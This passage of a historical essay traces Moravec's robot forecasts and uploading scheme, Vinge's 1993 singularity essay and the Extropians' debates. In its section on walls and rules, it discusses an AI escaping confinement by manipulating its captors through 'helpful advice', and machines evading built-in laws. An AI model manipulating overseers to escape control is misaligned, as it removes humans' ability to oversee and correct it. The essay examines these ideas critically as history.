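| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The first-generation robot would follow its program rigidly and have "the personality of a washing machine". If it got stuck in a cramped kitchen, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or buy different software. Its successor would try alternatives and remember which ones worked, and an owner could train it by saying "good" or "bad". In *After Life*, Moravec described a danger in this kind of learning. The robot would also learn to avoid whatever usually came before trouble. If those warnings did not weaken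 at each step in the chain of events, they could grow into a crippling phobia. Signals of success could likewise grow into an addiction.

A third-generation robot would rehearse its actions in a simulation, so it could learn to avoid a staircase by falling down a simulated one. It could also watch a person do a job and write its own program for the job. The fourth generation would add reasoning. If told that the bath was running, the robot would work out that the water was going to overflow, and would turn off the tap. Moravec expected to get this ability from the conventional AI industry, and in 1989 he thought it would be available "for wholesale purchase" by about 2030.

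Moravec kept the scheme in *Robot*. GBurch1 (1998), a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list, wrote in *BOOK* that *Robot* gave more detail on four generations between then and 2040.

By this timetable, robots in 2026 should be well into the third generation. The second generation should have found "jobs everywhere" by 2020, in what might be the largest industry on earth, but robot-making is still much smaller than car-making. Even the first generation was late, since by 2010 nobody was selling a cheap household robot that could cook, weed the garden and tune up the car with different programs. Moravec had already postponed that date. In *After Life* he thought such machines might be possible by 2000, while on his Carnegie Mellon University home page, *Hans Moravec*, he promised "mass-market utility robots before 2010". In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial mobile robots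 that steer by vision. He had expected universal robots to find their first market in factories, but a factory vehicle is only a small part of what he had forecast.

The hardware arrived on schedule. Moravec thought that a first-generation robot needed 1,000 MIPS, and by his own figures AI programs had half of that in 1998. If computing power had been the main obstacle, the robots should have followed within a few years. Their absence in 2010 supports Hanson's side of the argument.

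### Moving a mind out of a brain

Moravec wanted to take part in all this, not just watch. In *After Life* he wrote that a very long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". He dismissed even the best product of genetic engineering as a "second-rate kind of robot", since it would still be made of protein and slow neurons. Transplanting a brain into a robot body would leave the brain's limits in place, so he wanted to move the mind out of the brain. He described the operation in much more detail than Minsky did.

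The patient lies awake beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and general knowledge of how brains work to write a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs almost match the tissue's.

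The patient can then test the program by pressing a button. While the button is down, electrodes override the tissue and send the program's signals to the neighbouring cells, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of cells and moves on to the next one. Eventually the skull is empty and the whole mind is running in the computer. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new body, in a "style, color, and material" of their choice.

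The button tests only whether the program is accurate. If the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will go on as before and the patient will say that nothing has changed, even if some of the patient's experience has disappeared. The test therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that a program has experiences at all.

The forecast for home computers before 2030 does not apply to this operation either. Moravec's 1998 estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too little to simulate a real one. The estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. The surgeon's program has to reproduce the signals that individual cells at the edge of each layer would normally receive, which would presumably take much more computing power. A computer could therefore be fast enough for humanlike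 AI long before it was fast enough for an uploaded human.

### People as patterns

Even a perfect program preserves the patient only if a person can move from a brain to a machine. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called his view pattern identity. It holds that a person is the pattern of processes in the head and body, and that the material carrying the pattern does not matter. He contrasted this with body identity, the view that a person is their particular flesh. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he imagined replacing a failing brain bit by bit, much as Minsky had the year before. He wrote that people would then be "patterns that can migrate the information networks at will".

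Gradual replacement makes the view attractive because it is hard to name the step at which the patient dies. But many small changes can add up to a large one, and Moravec did not think the gradual method was essential. He mentioned that a mind could be transferred in faster ways, and that the finished program could run on several machines at once. Two copies that wake up in different rooms soon have different memories, so they can't both be the same individual in the ordinary sense. Moravec was content to call them versions of you. He recommended keeping a spare on tape, so that an accident would erase only the experiences since the last copy. Whether the spare would save the person who had the accident depends entirely on whether pattern identity is true.

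Moravec's longer forecast fits poorly with his search for a way to gain the advantages of machines "without loss of personal identity". He expected uploaded people to trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences, and he wrote that life, death and identity would then lose their present meaning. Minsky had worried that he would stop being Minsky if he took on all of Yo-Yo Ma's memories, but Moravec welcomed much the same process as a superior form of communication.

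### The reviews and the argument about consciousness

Serious publications paid attention to both books. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, the novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) told readers of the *New Yorker* that Moravec was in effect asking them to redraw the tree of life from the roots, with plants and animals no longer its main division. The physicist Roger Penrose, who believed that human minds do things no computer can, reviewed *Mind Children* for the *New York Review of Books* in *Matter Over Mind* (1990). Carnegie Mellon University's *Book Reviews of ROBOT* lists 18 reviews of the later book, in publications as varied as *Nature*, the *Washington Post*, the Foresight Institute's newsletter and *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. Not all of this attention was respectful. Jim Holt (1998) began *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* by saying that he associated robots with banal science fiction and the fantasies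 of lonely hackers.

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* for the *New York Times* in January 1999 and attacked its claims about consciousness. He relied on John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which he considered "devastating". In Searle's thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. The answers look intelligent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

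Four days after the review appeared, Moravec replied in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999) that computer scientists found the argument absurd. He wrote that a person following such rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes for each second of intelligent conversation. His own estimate of the brain implies about three million years, the time needed to carry out 100 trillion instructions at one per second.

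This weakens the Chinese Room as a guide to intuition, because nobody has a reliable sense of what a man with a rule book could accomplish in three million years. But Searle asked whether following rules could ever be sufficient for understanding, and the time it takes does not settle that. Moravec judged minds by outward performance. In the 1998 paper he noted that Kasparov had sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue while its builders insisted that it had none, and he predicted that engineers would be the last to admit that robots had minds. By Moravec's standard, a robot that performs well enough has a mind by definition. McGinn denied this, and better robots could not resolve the disagreement.

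### Why he wanted machines to succeed humanity

Moravec's case for succession starts from a history of information. *After Life* describes how information accumulated in genes through evolution, and then accumulated faster through learning and later culture. Machines with minds would let culture continue without its biological carriers. Tom Easton (1999) explained the phrase "mind children" in *The Reference Library*, where he reviewed *Robot* for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. By this reasoning, since minds are what make us most distinctively human, robots that came from our minds would be our children in a more important sense than the ordinary children who come from our bodies.

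On pages 100 and 101 of *Mind Children*, Moravec calls intelligent machines a threat but still wants them built quickly. The disasters he gave as reasons don't all support him equally. The sun's death is billions of years away, so it is no reason to hurry. A virus or an asteroid might come sooner, which is a reason to develop better technology, but not obviously technology that replaces its makers. The argument works best for someone who already counts the survival of machines as the survival of humanity, so it depends on his metaphor of machines as humanity's children.

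Unlike Minsky in 1994, Moravec asked what the machines would want and how people could control them. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he expected robot companies to do nearly all productive work by about 2050. People without jobs could not buy what the robots made, so governments would tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and Moravec had few qualms about this because engineers could build them to enjoy serving.

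Moravec looked forward to being replaced by advanced AI, but he also proposed fairly specific ways to control it. He suggested building laws into the part of a machine-run company's system that judges outcomes, so that the company would not want to cheat. He admitted that these companies might find "creative interpretations" of the laws, and that people would need time to tune them. Because a rogue superhuman machine could still appear by accident or malice, lawful companies would have a duty to suppress it together, and anti-trust rules would stop any company from growing too large.

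They would apply only on Earth. Anyone who wanted to become a machine without limits would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on the planet. In space, these ex-humans would mix with companies that had outlived their owners. Moravec called both kinds "Exes" and left them free to redesign themselves. He thought most would stay decent because immortal beings need a good reputation in order to trade. But that would do little to protect biological humans, who would have little to trade. Moravec expected people who stayed on Earth too long before becoming Exes to risk being eaten by those who had left earlier.

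The cultural critic Mark Dery challenged Moravec on the morality of progress that leaves people behind. In the 1995 essay, Moravec offered those people a comfortable income in the short run, funded by a tax on robot companies, although this would help only those whose government could collect the tax. He offered them much less in the long run, when he expected the Exes to turn all the matter they reached into computing machinery, in a wave moving at nearly the speed of light. The robots defending Earth would be "helpless" against it. He suggested that the planet and its people might continue as simulations inside far larger minds, which would replay human history whenever it interested them.

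## Vernor Vinge and the 1993 singularity essay

Moravec described in detail the world after machines took over, including its pensions. Vernor Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates of computing power but thought nobody could describe a world run by minds better than their own. Both men gave keynote talks at a NASA symposium in March 1993, where Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

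The organisers wanted speakers who had made major contributions in two fields, according to the foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Moravec was a roboticist who had also proposed using tethers for transport in orbit. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a well-known science fiction writer. Five of his works won Hugo Awards, among the main prizes in science fiction, according to the introduction to *What is the Singularity?*, a reprint of Vinge (1993). He drew on both careers in the essay, and nine of its 30 listed sources are works of fiction, two of them his own.

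### True Names and the wall across the future

In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), to which Minsky later added an epilogue, hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real identities, because anyone who learns a hacker's true name has power over them. Salon (1999) pointed out that the novella appeared three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and called it "eerily prescient" about life online.

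Two parts of the novella's plot reappear in the essay. The villain, the Mailman, answers messages only after long delays and turns out to be a program too slow for live conversation. In 1993 Vinge cited the novella when he raised the possibility that a humanlike mind could run on weak hardware, though he thought this far-fetched. To fight the Mailman, two hackers seize much of the world's computing power, and their minds briefly grow far more powerful than any human mind. The essay calls this way of reaching superhuman intelligence "intelligence amplification."

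Vinge used the word "singularity" two years after the novella, in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that this already haunted science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

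Vinge's claim that prediction fails began partly as a complaint about writing fiction. In the essay, he says that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist can hardly write convincing dialogue for a character much cleverer than the novelist. But a forecaster doesn't need that much detail, and may only want to know whether people will survive.

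### Hardware, software and the years 2005 to 2030

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better computer hardware: machines that wake up, networks that wake up with their users, and close links between people and computers. The fourth is biological. Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children* and concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years. To tie his prediction to fixed dates, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

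Vinge did not derive those dates step by step. At the Thinking Machines workshop of 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power. That gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's window. But Vinge expected the software to need many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. By that reasoning, AI should come later than the hardware dates. Intelligence amplification might come sooner, since it does not need a machine equal to a brain, but Vinge did not give this as his reason for keeping the earlier dates.

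As warning signs of the singularity, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to spread faster. He said that when he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination. He thought the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only "tweaking some parameters".

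### What comes from Good and what Vinge added

Vinge takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and supports it with his own analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments even faster would outpace people in the same way.

Vinge rejects Good's hope that the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. He writes that it would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He also complains that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. This is a fair criticism of Good's 1965 paper, but Good had faced some of those consequences in his remarks of 1959 and 1970.

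Vinge also adds routes to superhuman intelligence that need no independent machine, dates, and the claim that existing models of the world will stop working. This last claim distinguishes a singularity from an intelligence explosion, and it is the least supported part of the essay. About what happens a month or two afterwards, Vinge says he has "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humans among the animals.

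### Why walls and rules would fail

Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that people could safely use superhuman machines by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the captors would last almost two years for the prisoner, who could surely, eventually, think of "helpful advice" that happened to bring about their release.

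The captive's only advantage in this example is speed, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. He thinks strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality, would be much harder to imagine or contain. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind, which might run at high speed for a thousand years without producing one human insight.

The thought experiment makes a good case against relying on confinement to control a machine that people want to consult, because any useful answer also gives the machine a way to influence them. However, Vinge assumes that the machine would want to escape, as a human prisoner obviously would, and gives no reason why it must.

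Vinge argues against built-in rules mainly because of competition. Rules strict enough to be safe, he says, would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and people competing with one another would choose the more dangerous model. He applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. The argument would be much weaker if safety reduced performance only slightly, or if rivals could check that everyone was keeping the rules, but Vinge considers neither case.

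Vinge thought extinction might not be the worst result. Superhuman systems might still need components of roughly human intelligence, and some of these could be humanlike minds with a dedication that people in 1993 would have treated as madness. He did not expect to control the new minds, so he looked for reasons they might be kind. In the essay he recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He could not find the source and admitted that most of his friends did not believe the idea. In notes for a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) gave a more practical reason. Disasters can happen to any kind of being, and ordinary humans would make a good "all-purpose backup".

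### Amplifying people instead

The essay's most detailed proposals concern intelligence amplification. Vinge thought it would probably be much easier than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, building software that helps a group think better than its members, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might reach the singularity first. He also discussed direct links to the nervous system. A connection carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but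 using it would require extremely precise electrodes and a detailed understanding of vision.

Amplification appealed because people could take part in the change rather than just watch it. Vinge had also hoped to find that it was safer, but he reported that he had not. One informal reviewer warned him that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge reasoned that humans carry millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. His opinion had changed little by 2010, when he said that sudden, extreme amplification would not be especially safe because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though a gradual version might be.

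Vinge also doubted that a person with amplified intelligence would remain the same person. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing and might end up with little in common with the original person. He found this intimidating even in the best future he could imagine, though Moravec had earlier been fairly cheerful about the same problem.

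### What the NASA invitation proves

NASA's name on the essay makes it look more official than it was. Vision-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at the Lewis Research Center, held the symposium at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, for people with "an interest in speculative far-term concepts". The group said that mere visions need a "less rigorous environment" before anyone can formally propose them as projects. According to the catalogue entry for the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the aim was to encourage thinking about space technology for the next thousand years. The volume includes work on robot vision and rocket simulation, as well as a proposal to organise the colonisation of the Milky Way.

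The invitation shows that some working engineers at a government laboratory thought Vinge worth hearing, partly because of his fiction. It is evidence that such ideas circulated beyond enthusiasts in California. But the invitation did not amount to peer review of his thesis. The organisers had asked for speculation, and the proceedings record no referee who checked the date range or the argument about confinement.

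The audience could question the speakers during the panel discussion. Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher who worked on remotely operated robots, saw a collision coming and asked whether machines that put people out of business in 50 years were really "where we want to be". Moravec answered that the machines would simply become part of the landscape.

### Objections, and what would count against a singularity

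Vinge's claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He says that people must discard their models, but then describes minds that merge, copy parts of themselves and communicate at varying speeds. He also urges people to set good "initial conditions", which only makes sense if they can foresee some of the effects.

Vinge never really withdrew the claim. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". In his 2010 talk he asked whether anyone now knew more about the world after the singularity. He still answered no, though he thought the approach to it should be easier to study. The flatworm comparison overstates the case because people, unlike flatworms, have theories, including physics, which would presumably still limit what a superhuman mind could do.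 It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that people could not predict such a mind's particular choices.

The novelist Bruce Sterling made a different argument against the idea in a talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *the singularity your future as a black hole*. He called it an "end-of-history notion" and said it was becoming dated, since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. It was too early to test Vinge's forecast this way, because the period it covered had not yet begun.

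A more serious doubt is whether intelligence compounds. Vinge wrote that there "seems no reason" why progress should not produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale, but each improvement could be harder to find than the last. At the 1993 panel, the moderator Geoffrey Landis asked how a mind could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it could not, if designing a thing means understanding it as well as a cabinet-maker understands a cabinet. He said builders could instead let tools generate partial solutions, keep whatever worked and repeat the process, without understanding the final result. This is a good answer to Landis, but it doesn't establish that the second step would be quicker than the first. The method also makes control harder, since the builders would not know exactly what they had made.

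Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In 1993 he accepted that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, and that computers might therefore be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. When Wired asked him where he would travel in time, he chose fifty years ahead, which he thought was long enough either for the singularity to happen or for people to learn in detail why it could not. The exchange is in *Singular Visionary* (2010), an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995.

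Vinge gave his fullest list of symptoms of a failed singularity in his 2007 talk. The basic failure would be that nobody ever works out how to write the software. Software engineers would still do the programming, and large automation projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Demand for faster chips would then fall, and manufacturers would slow down even without reaching a physical limit. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

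He then sketched three futures without one. In the first, nuclear powers return to the standoff of mutually assured destruction. In the "Golden Age", population gently declines and living standards rise everywhere. The "Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, and the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that he thought it the most probable of the three. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would require launch costs at least ten times lower. (At the end of the 1993 panel, when the speakers each named a technology they wanted immediately, he had asked for cheap transport to orbit.)

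Vinge consistently called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a nuclear war that prevented it would not count against his judgement. In 2010 he added that one of the strongest arguments for the singularity was the number of separate projects that might lead to it. But these projects are not fully independent, because several would fail together if hardware progress stalled or if intelligence did not compound.

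### The date range in 2026

Vinge reaffirmed the window in 2010, and in October 2026 it has about four years left. His later definition requires creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no set of test results covers that much. AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, which fits poorly with the "Age of Failed Dreams", a scenario in which software still depends on engineers. But high scores do not show that a runaway has begun, which would require each generation of systems to produce a better one faster than the last, with people mattering less and less. Expert forecasts in 2026 for AI that broadly matches people range from the next few years to around the middle of the century, so his window remains possible but disputed.

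Even at the end of 2030, it may be unclear whether the singularity has occurred. In his September 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition happens very quickly, from a soft takeoff, which takes years. He said that in a soft takeoff, people might still be arguing about when it began and when it ended.

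## How the Extropians took up the scientists' books, 1988 to 2001

In September 1998, subscribers to the Extropians' mailing list had been arguing for more than a week about what Vinge meant by the singularity when Robin Hanson forwarded them Vinge's answer. In it, Vinge was already writing about hard and soft takeoffs. The group was ten years old by then, and Moravec and Minsky had both given keynote talks at its conferences.

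### A small movement with a magazine

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. McClellan (1995) reports in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, that More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor to be frozen. More then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. There he met Tom Morrow, and they started the magazine *Extropy*.

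The first issue of the magazine *Extropy* came out in August or September 1988 with a print run of 50, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The mailing list followed in 1991, and Max More announced the Extropy Institute in the magazine's ninth issue, in July 1992. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The word is a metaphor for what people loosely think of as the opposite of decay, and nobody can measure extropy as a physicist measures entropy.

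In 1995 the movement had only about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment, and More admitted that the institute had barely enough money to keep going.

Extropian politics were libertarian. Max More told McClellan that the oceans and the air should have private owners, because anyone can pollute a commons without paying. Krieger, Forste and colleagues wrote in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that progress needs both variety and the elimination of whatever doesn't work. They accused conservatives of hating variety and liberals of refusing to let any person or idea fail. The Extropy Institute's introduction to its 1997 conference, in *Conferences & Summits*, lists extreme environmentalists, postmodernists and "Luddites" among the institute's opponents.

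McClellan mocked much about the Extropians, including their special handshake, but he also wrote that scientists in respectable American research laboratories were discussing the same ideas. If he was right, an Extropian could have learned about uploading without reading Moravec's books, so a resemblance between their views is weak evidence of his influence. Reading lists, citations, conference programmes and members' own recollections are better evidence.

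### What they read

Krieger and colleagues list ten books that they say cover the basics of Extropian thought "pretty well". The list includes *Mind Children*, Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for doing without government. It includes nothing by Minsky or Vinge.

The list is less official than it looks. A reader of the FAQ took it from Eric Watt Forste's answer to "a distantly related question", and it survives in a selection that reader later edited for his own website. It is good evidence of what one active member recommended, but not of how many others read the books.

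The FAQ's answers on uploading and the singularity are more useful because they apply the scientists' ideas. The answer on uploading names Moravec as the most prominent researcher to propose that a computer model of someone's nervous system would have that person's personality and identity. It then describes replacing the brain's neurons one at a time and refers readers to *Mind Children* for more. It also explains that "uploading" replaced the earlier term "downloading" because, in computing, downloading suggests a move to a smaller machine, and the Extropians expected to move to a bigger one.

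The answer on the singularity credits Vinge with popularising the concept, but cites his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, not the NASA essay. In the novel, humanity vanishes during a period of very rapid progress, and people who were in suspended animation at the time cannot work out where everyone went. The Extropians' own definition, which comes before Vinge's, is that progress will speed up until it approaches physical limits such as the speed of light, so there must be one time in history when it is fastest. Unlike Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions, this implies a slowdown afterwards.

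The most common guess for the date was about 2035. The supporting calculation is based on a brain with 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses that can fire 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10^17 bits per second. A personal computer of 1998 processed about 1.9 × 10^10 bits per second. The brain was therefore about 50,000 times as powerful as 100 such computers, which together cost as much as hiring one engineer. If performance for the price doubled every two years, computers would close the gap in about 31 years.

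Moravec had made the same kind of estimate, but he extrapolated from the retina, while the Extropian calculation is based on the number of synapses and includes no citations. Its author may have adapted Moravec's method or thought of the idea independently, since anyone who believes that computing power is the obstacle will want to estimate how much is needed.

The magazine's contents, as listed in Reboil's *Extropy*, are firmer evidence. Max More, writing as O'Connor, reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue. Moravec contributed two articles, and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and others wrote about uploading in later issues. Neither Minsky nor Vinge appears as an author in any of the issues listed.

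### One reader's account

In July 1999, Jim Fehlinger, a subscriber, recalled in *Remembrance of things transhuman (long)* that he had found Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* in a supermarket in 1963, when he was in sixth grade (Fehlinger, 1999). He took it to school and brought up Clarke's speculations about immortality in class. Some of the children got angry, and the teacher reassured everyone that it was all nonsense.

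He then read the novels of Olaf Stapledon, in which humanity changes over millions of years. In about 1976 a friend startled him by saying that no recognisable human beings would be left within a thousand years. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* shortened this to a few hundred years. In the second part of the post, *Remembrance of things transhuman (rest)*, he credits *Mind Children* with seriously suggesting that this change might happen in his own lifetime. He remembered best the book's gradual operation for moving a mind out of the brain. He found the Extropians online in 1997. The only really new thing he found there was Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into The Singularity*, which argued that a singularity within decades was unavoidable unless some disaster prevented it.

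Fehlinger's account is useful because it separates what each book added. He already had the idea that humans would turn into something else, and would have had it without Moravec's work. Moravec and Vinge changed when he expected it to happen, and Moravec also gave him a mechanism. Fehlinger was recalling this years later for people who shared his interests, and his memory can't represent everyone on the list. But it is a reason not to assume that readers got the idea from a book on their reading list.

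### The scientists at the conferences

Between 1994 and 2001 the institute held five conferences, and well-known technologists spoke at all of them.

| Conference | Speaker | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Extro 1, Sunnyvale, 1994 | Moravec | Keynote, "The Age of Robots" |
| Extro 2, Santa Monica, 1995 | Minsky | Keynote, "Why Freud was the First Good AI Theorist" |
| Extro 3, San Jose, 1997 | Drexler | Keynote, "How to be Cautious and Conservative" |
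| | Minsky | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity |
| Extro 4, Berkeley, 1999 | Vinge | Talk, "The Near and the Far" |
| Extro 5, San Jose, 2001 | Kurzweil | Keynote, "The Singularity Is Near" |

A programme proves that the organisers wanted these speakers and that the speakers were willing to be listed, but it gives very little evidence of what anyone learned from them. Minsky's 1995 title, for instance, does not suggest a talk about replacing the brain.

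Moravec's talk is easier to assess because he published the text. *The Age of Robots* sets out his four generations of robots, and he dated it June 1993, ten months before the conference. His Carnegie Mellon University CV lists an article with the same title in German, printed by a Zurich journal in March 1994, and a lecture with that title at a university in Minnesota ten days before he addressed the Extropians. He had also presented "Pigs in Cyberspace" to the American Library Association in June 1992, before the magazine *Extropy* printed it the following January.

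Moravec did not develop these ideas for the Extropians, who were one of his many audiences, along with NASA, the US Navy, a Unitarian church and, in 2004, a class of sixth graders. They seem to have taken from him mainly what suited them. In the abstract of *The Age of Robots*, he let the reader decide whether humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. The Extropians much preferred to transform themselves. One of them told McClellan which bodies he would like after uploading, and the FAQ cites *Mind Children* on the uploading operation, not for the argument that robots deserve to inherit the earth.

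### Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky

Four people who discussed these books on the list or at the conferences later became prominent in arguments about superhuman machines. Robin Hanson was the most established Extropian writer among them. He published two articles about uploads in *Extropy*, and in 1995 McClellan singled him out as the Extropians' chief thinker. In 1997 he sat on the AI panel with Minsky.

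Hanson also drew on Moravec's work. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he asked what it would take for a technology to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. Over the last few centuries, he wrote, population had doubled about every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, a figure he supported with a link to Moravec's paper of the same year. He did not adopt Moravec's conclusion, which he had criticised in his commentary on that paper.

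The Extropians' argument about Vinge in September 1998 is an example of how they handled the scientists' claims. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) begins with two of these claims, one being that faster processors would bring much faster progress. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains stayed at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of economic growth. Hal Finney, a regular contributor, replied that there might not be enough computing power yet, and that the growth of computers might set the pace once they outdid all human brains combined. Hanson answered that the economy would then double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for what Vinge described.

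The other claim was that people cannot understand minds far above their own, just as insects cannot understand people. Finney pointed out that insects do well at predicting the few things about people that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. People might likewise predict some of what a superhuman mind would do without understanding its thoughts. This answer to Vinge is better than most published ones because it accepts his analogy and shows that the analogy supports a weaker conclusion.

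Vinge replied with a more modest claim, that superhuman intelligence was plausible fairly soon and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He called it foolish to bet, but ranked the possibilities, putting a very hard takeoff from large numbers of small networked devices first and failure to master complex software second. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle," and complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

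Nick Bostrom had argued in the same discussion for a singularity through nanotechnology and uploading. Vinge answered that he had not ruled this out, and that uploading had the advantage of avoiding most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible. Bostrom was as much a guest of the Extropians as a member. At Extro 4 in 1999 he reported on behalf of the World Transhumanist Association, while Anders Sandberg spoke for Aleph, a Swedish group. Sandberg had lectured at the 1997 conference on extending human memory and intelligence. Bostrom commissioned Moravec's 1998 paper, and Sandberg criticised it.

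Yudkowsky, then a teenager, owed more to Vinge. Fehlinger reports that, by Yudkowsky's account, a single paragraph in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, led him to his view of the singularity. Fehlinger's report is second-hand, but it repeats what Yudkowsky had published on his website, where any subscriber could check it.

On the list, Yudkowsky argued that AI would advance through a few big breakthroughs. Hanson thought that progress in AI pointed to many small insights, each taking years of reading and experience to acquire. A machine that needs only a few breakthroughs might improve itself suddenly, whereas one that needs millions of small facts would have to collect them first. Hanson asked whether anyone except Yudkowsky found his case a persuasive technical analysis. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that the technical version was in his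 essay *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was long enough to bring the mailing list "to its knees". He offered no economic equations and thought they had a poor record of prediction.

These exchanges show that early singularitarians knew the scientists' work and argued about it in detail. But they aren't enough to trace where most of the group's ideas started, partly because the record is incomplete. Luke Muehlhauser posted online the messages he could find from 1998 onward, and a reader who copied the archive noticed that it also contained some from 1996 and 1997. The first five years of discussion, when members were presumably reading *Mind Children* for the first time, are still missing.

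### What the scientists took from the Extropians

There is much less evidence that the Extropians' ideas influenced the scientists. In the clearest case, Hanson's commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper prompted Moravec to reply and develop a new model, but it did not obviously change his forecast.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do all the work instead, and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), so speed becomes infinite at t = 1, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

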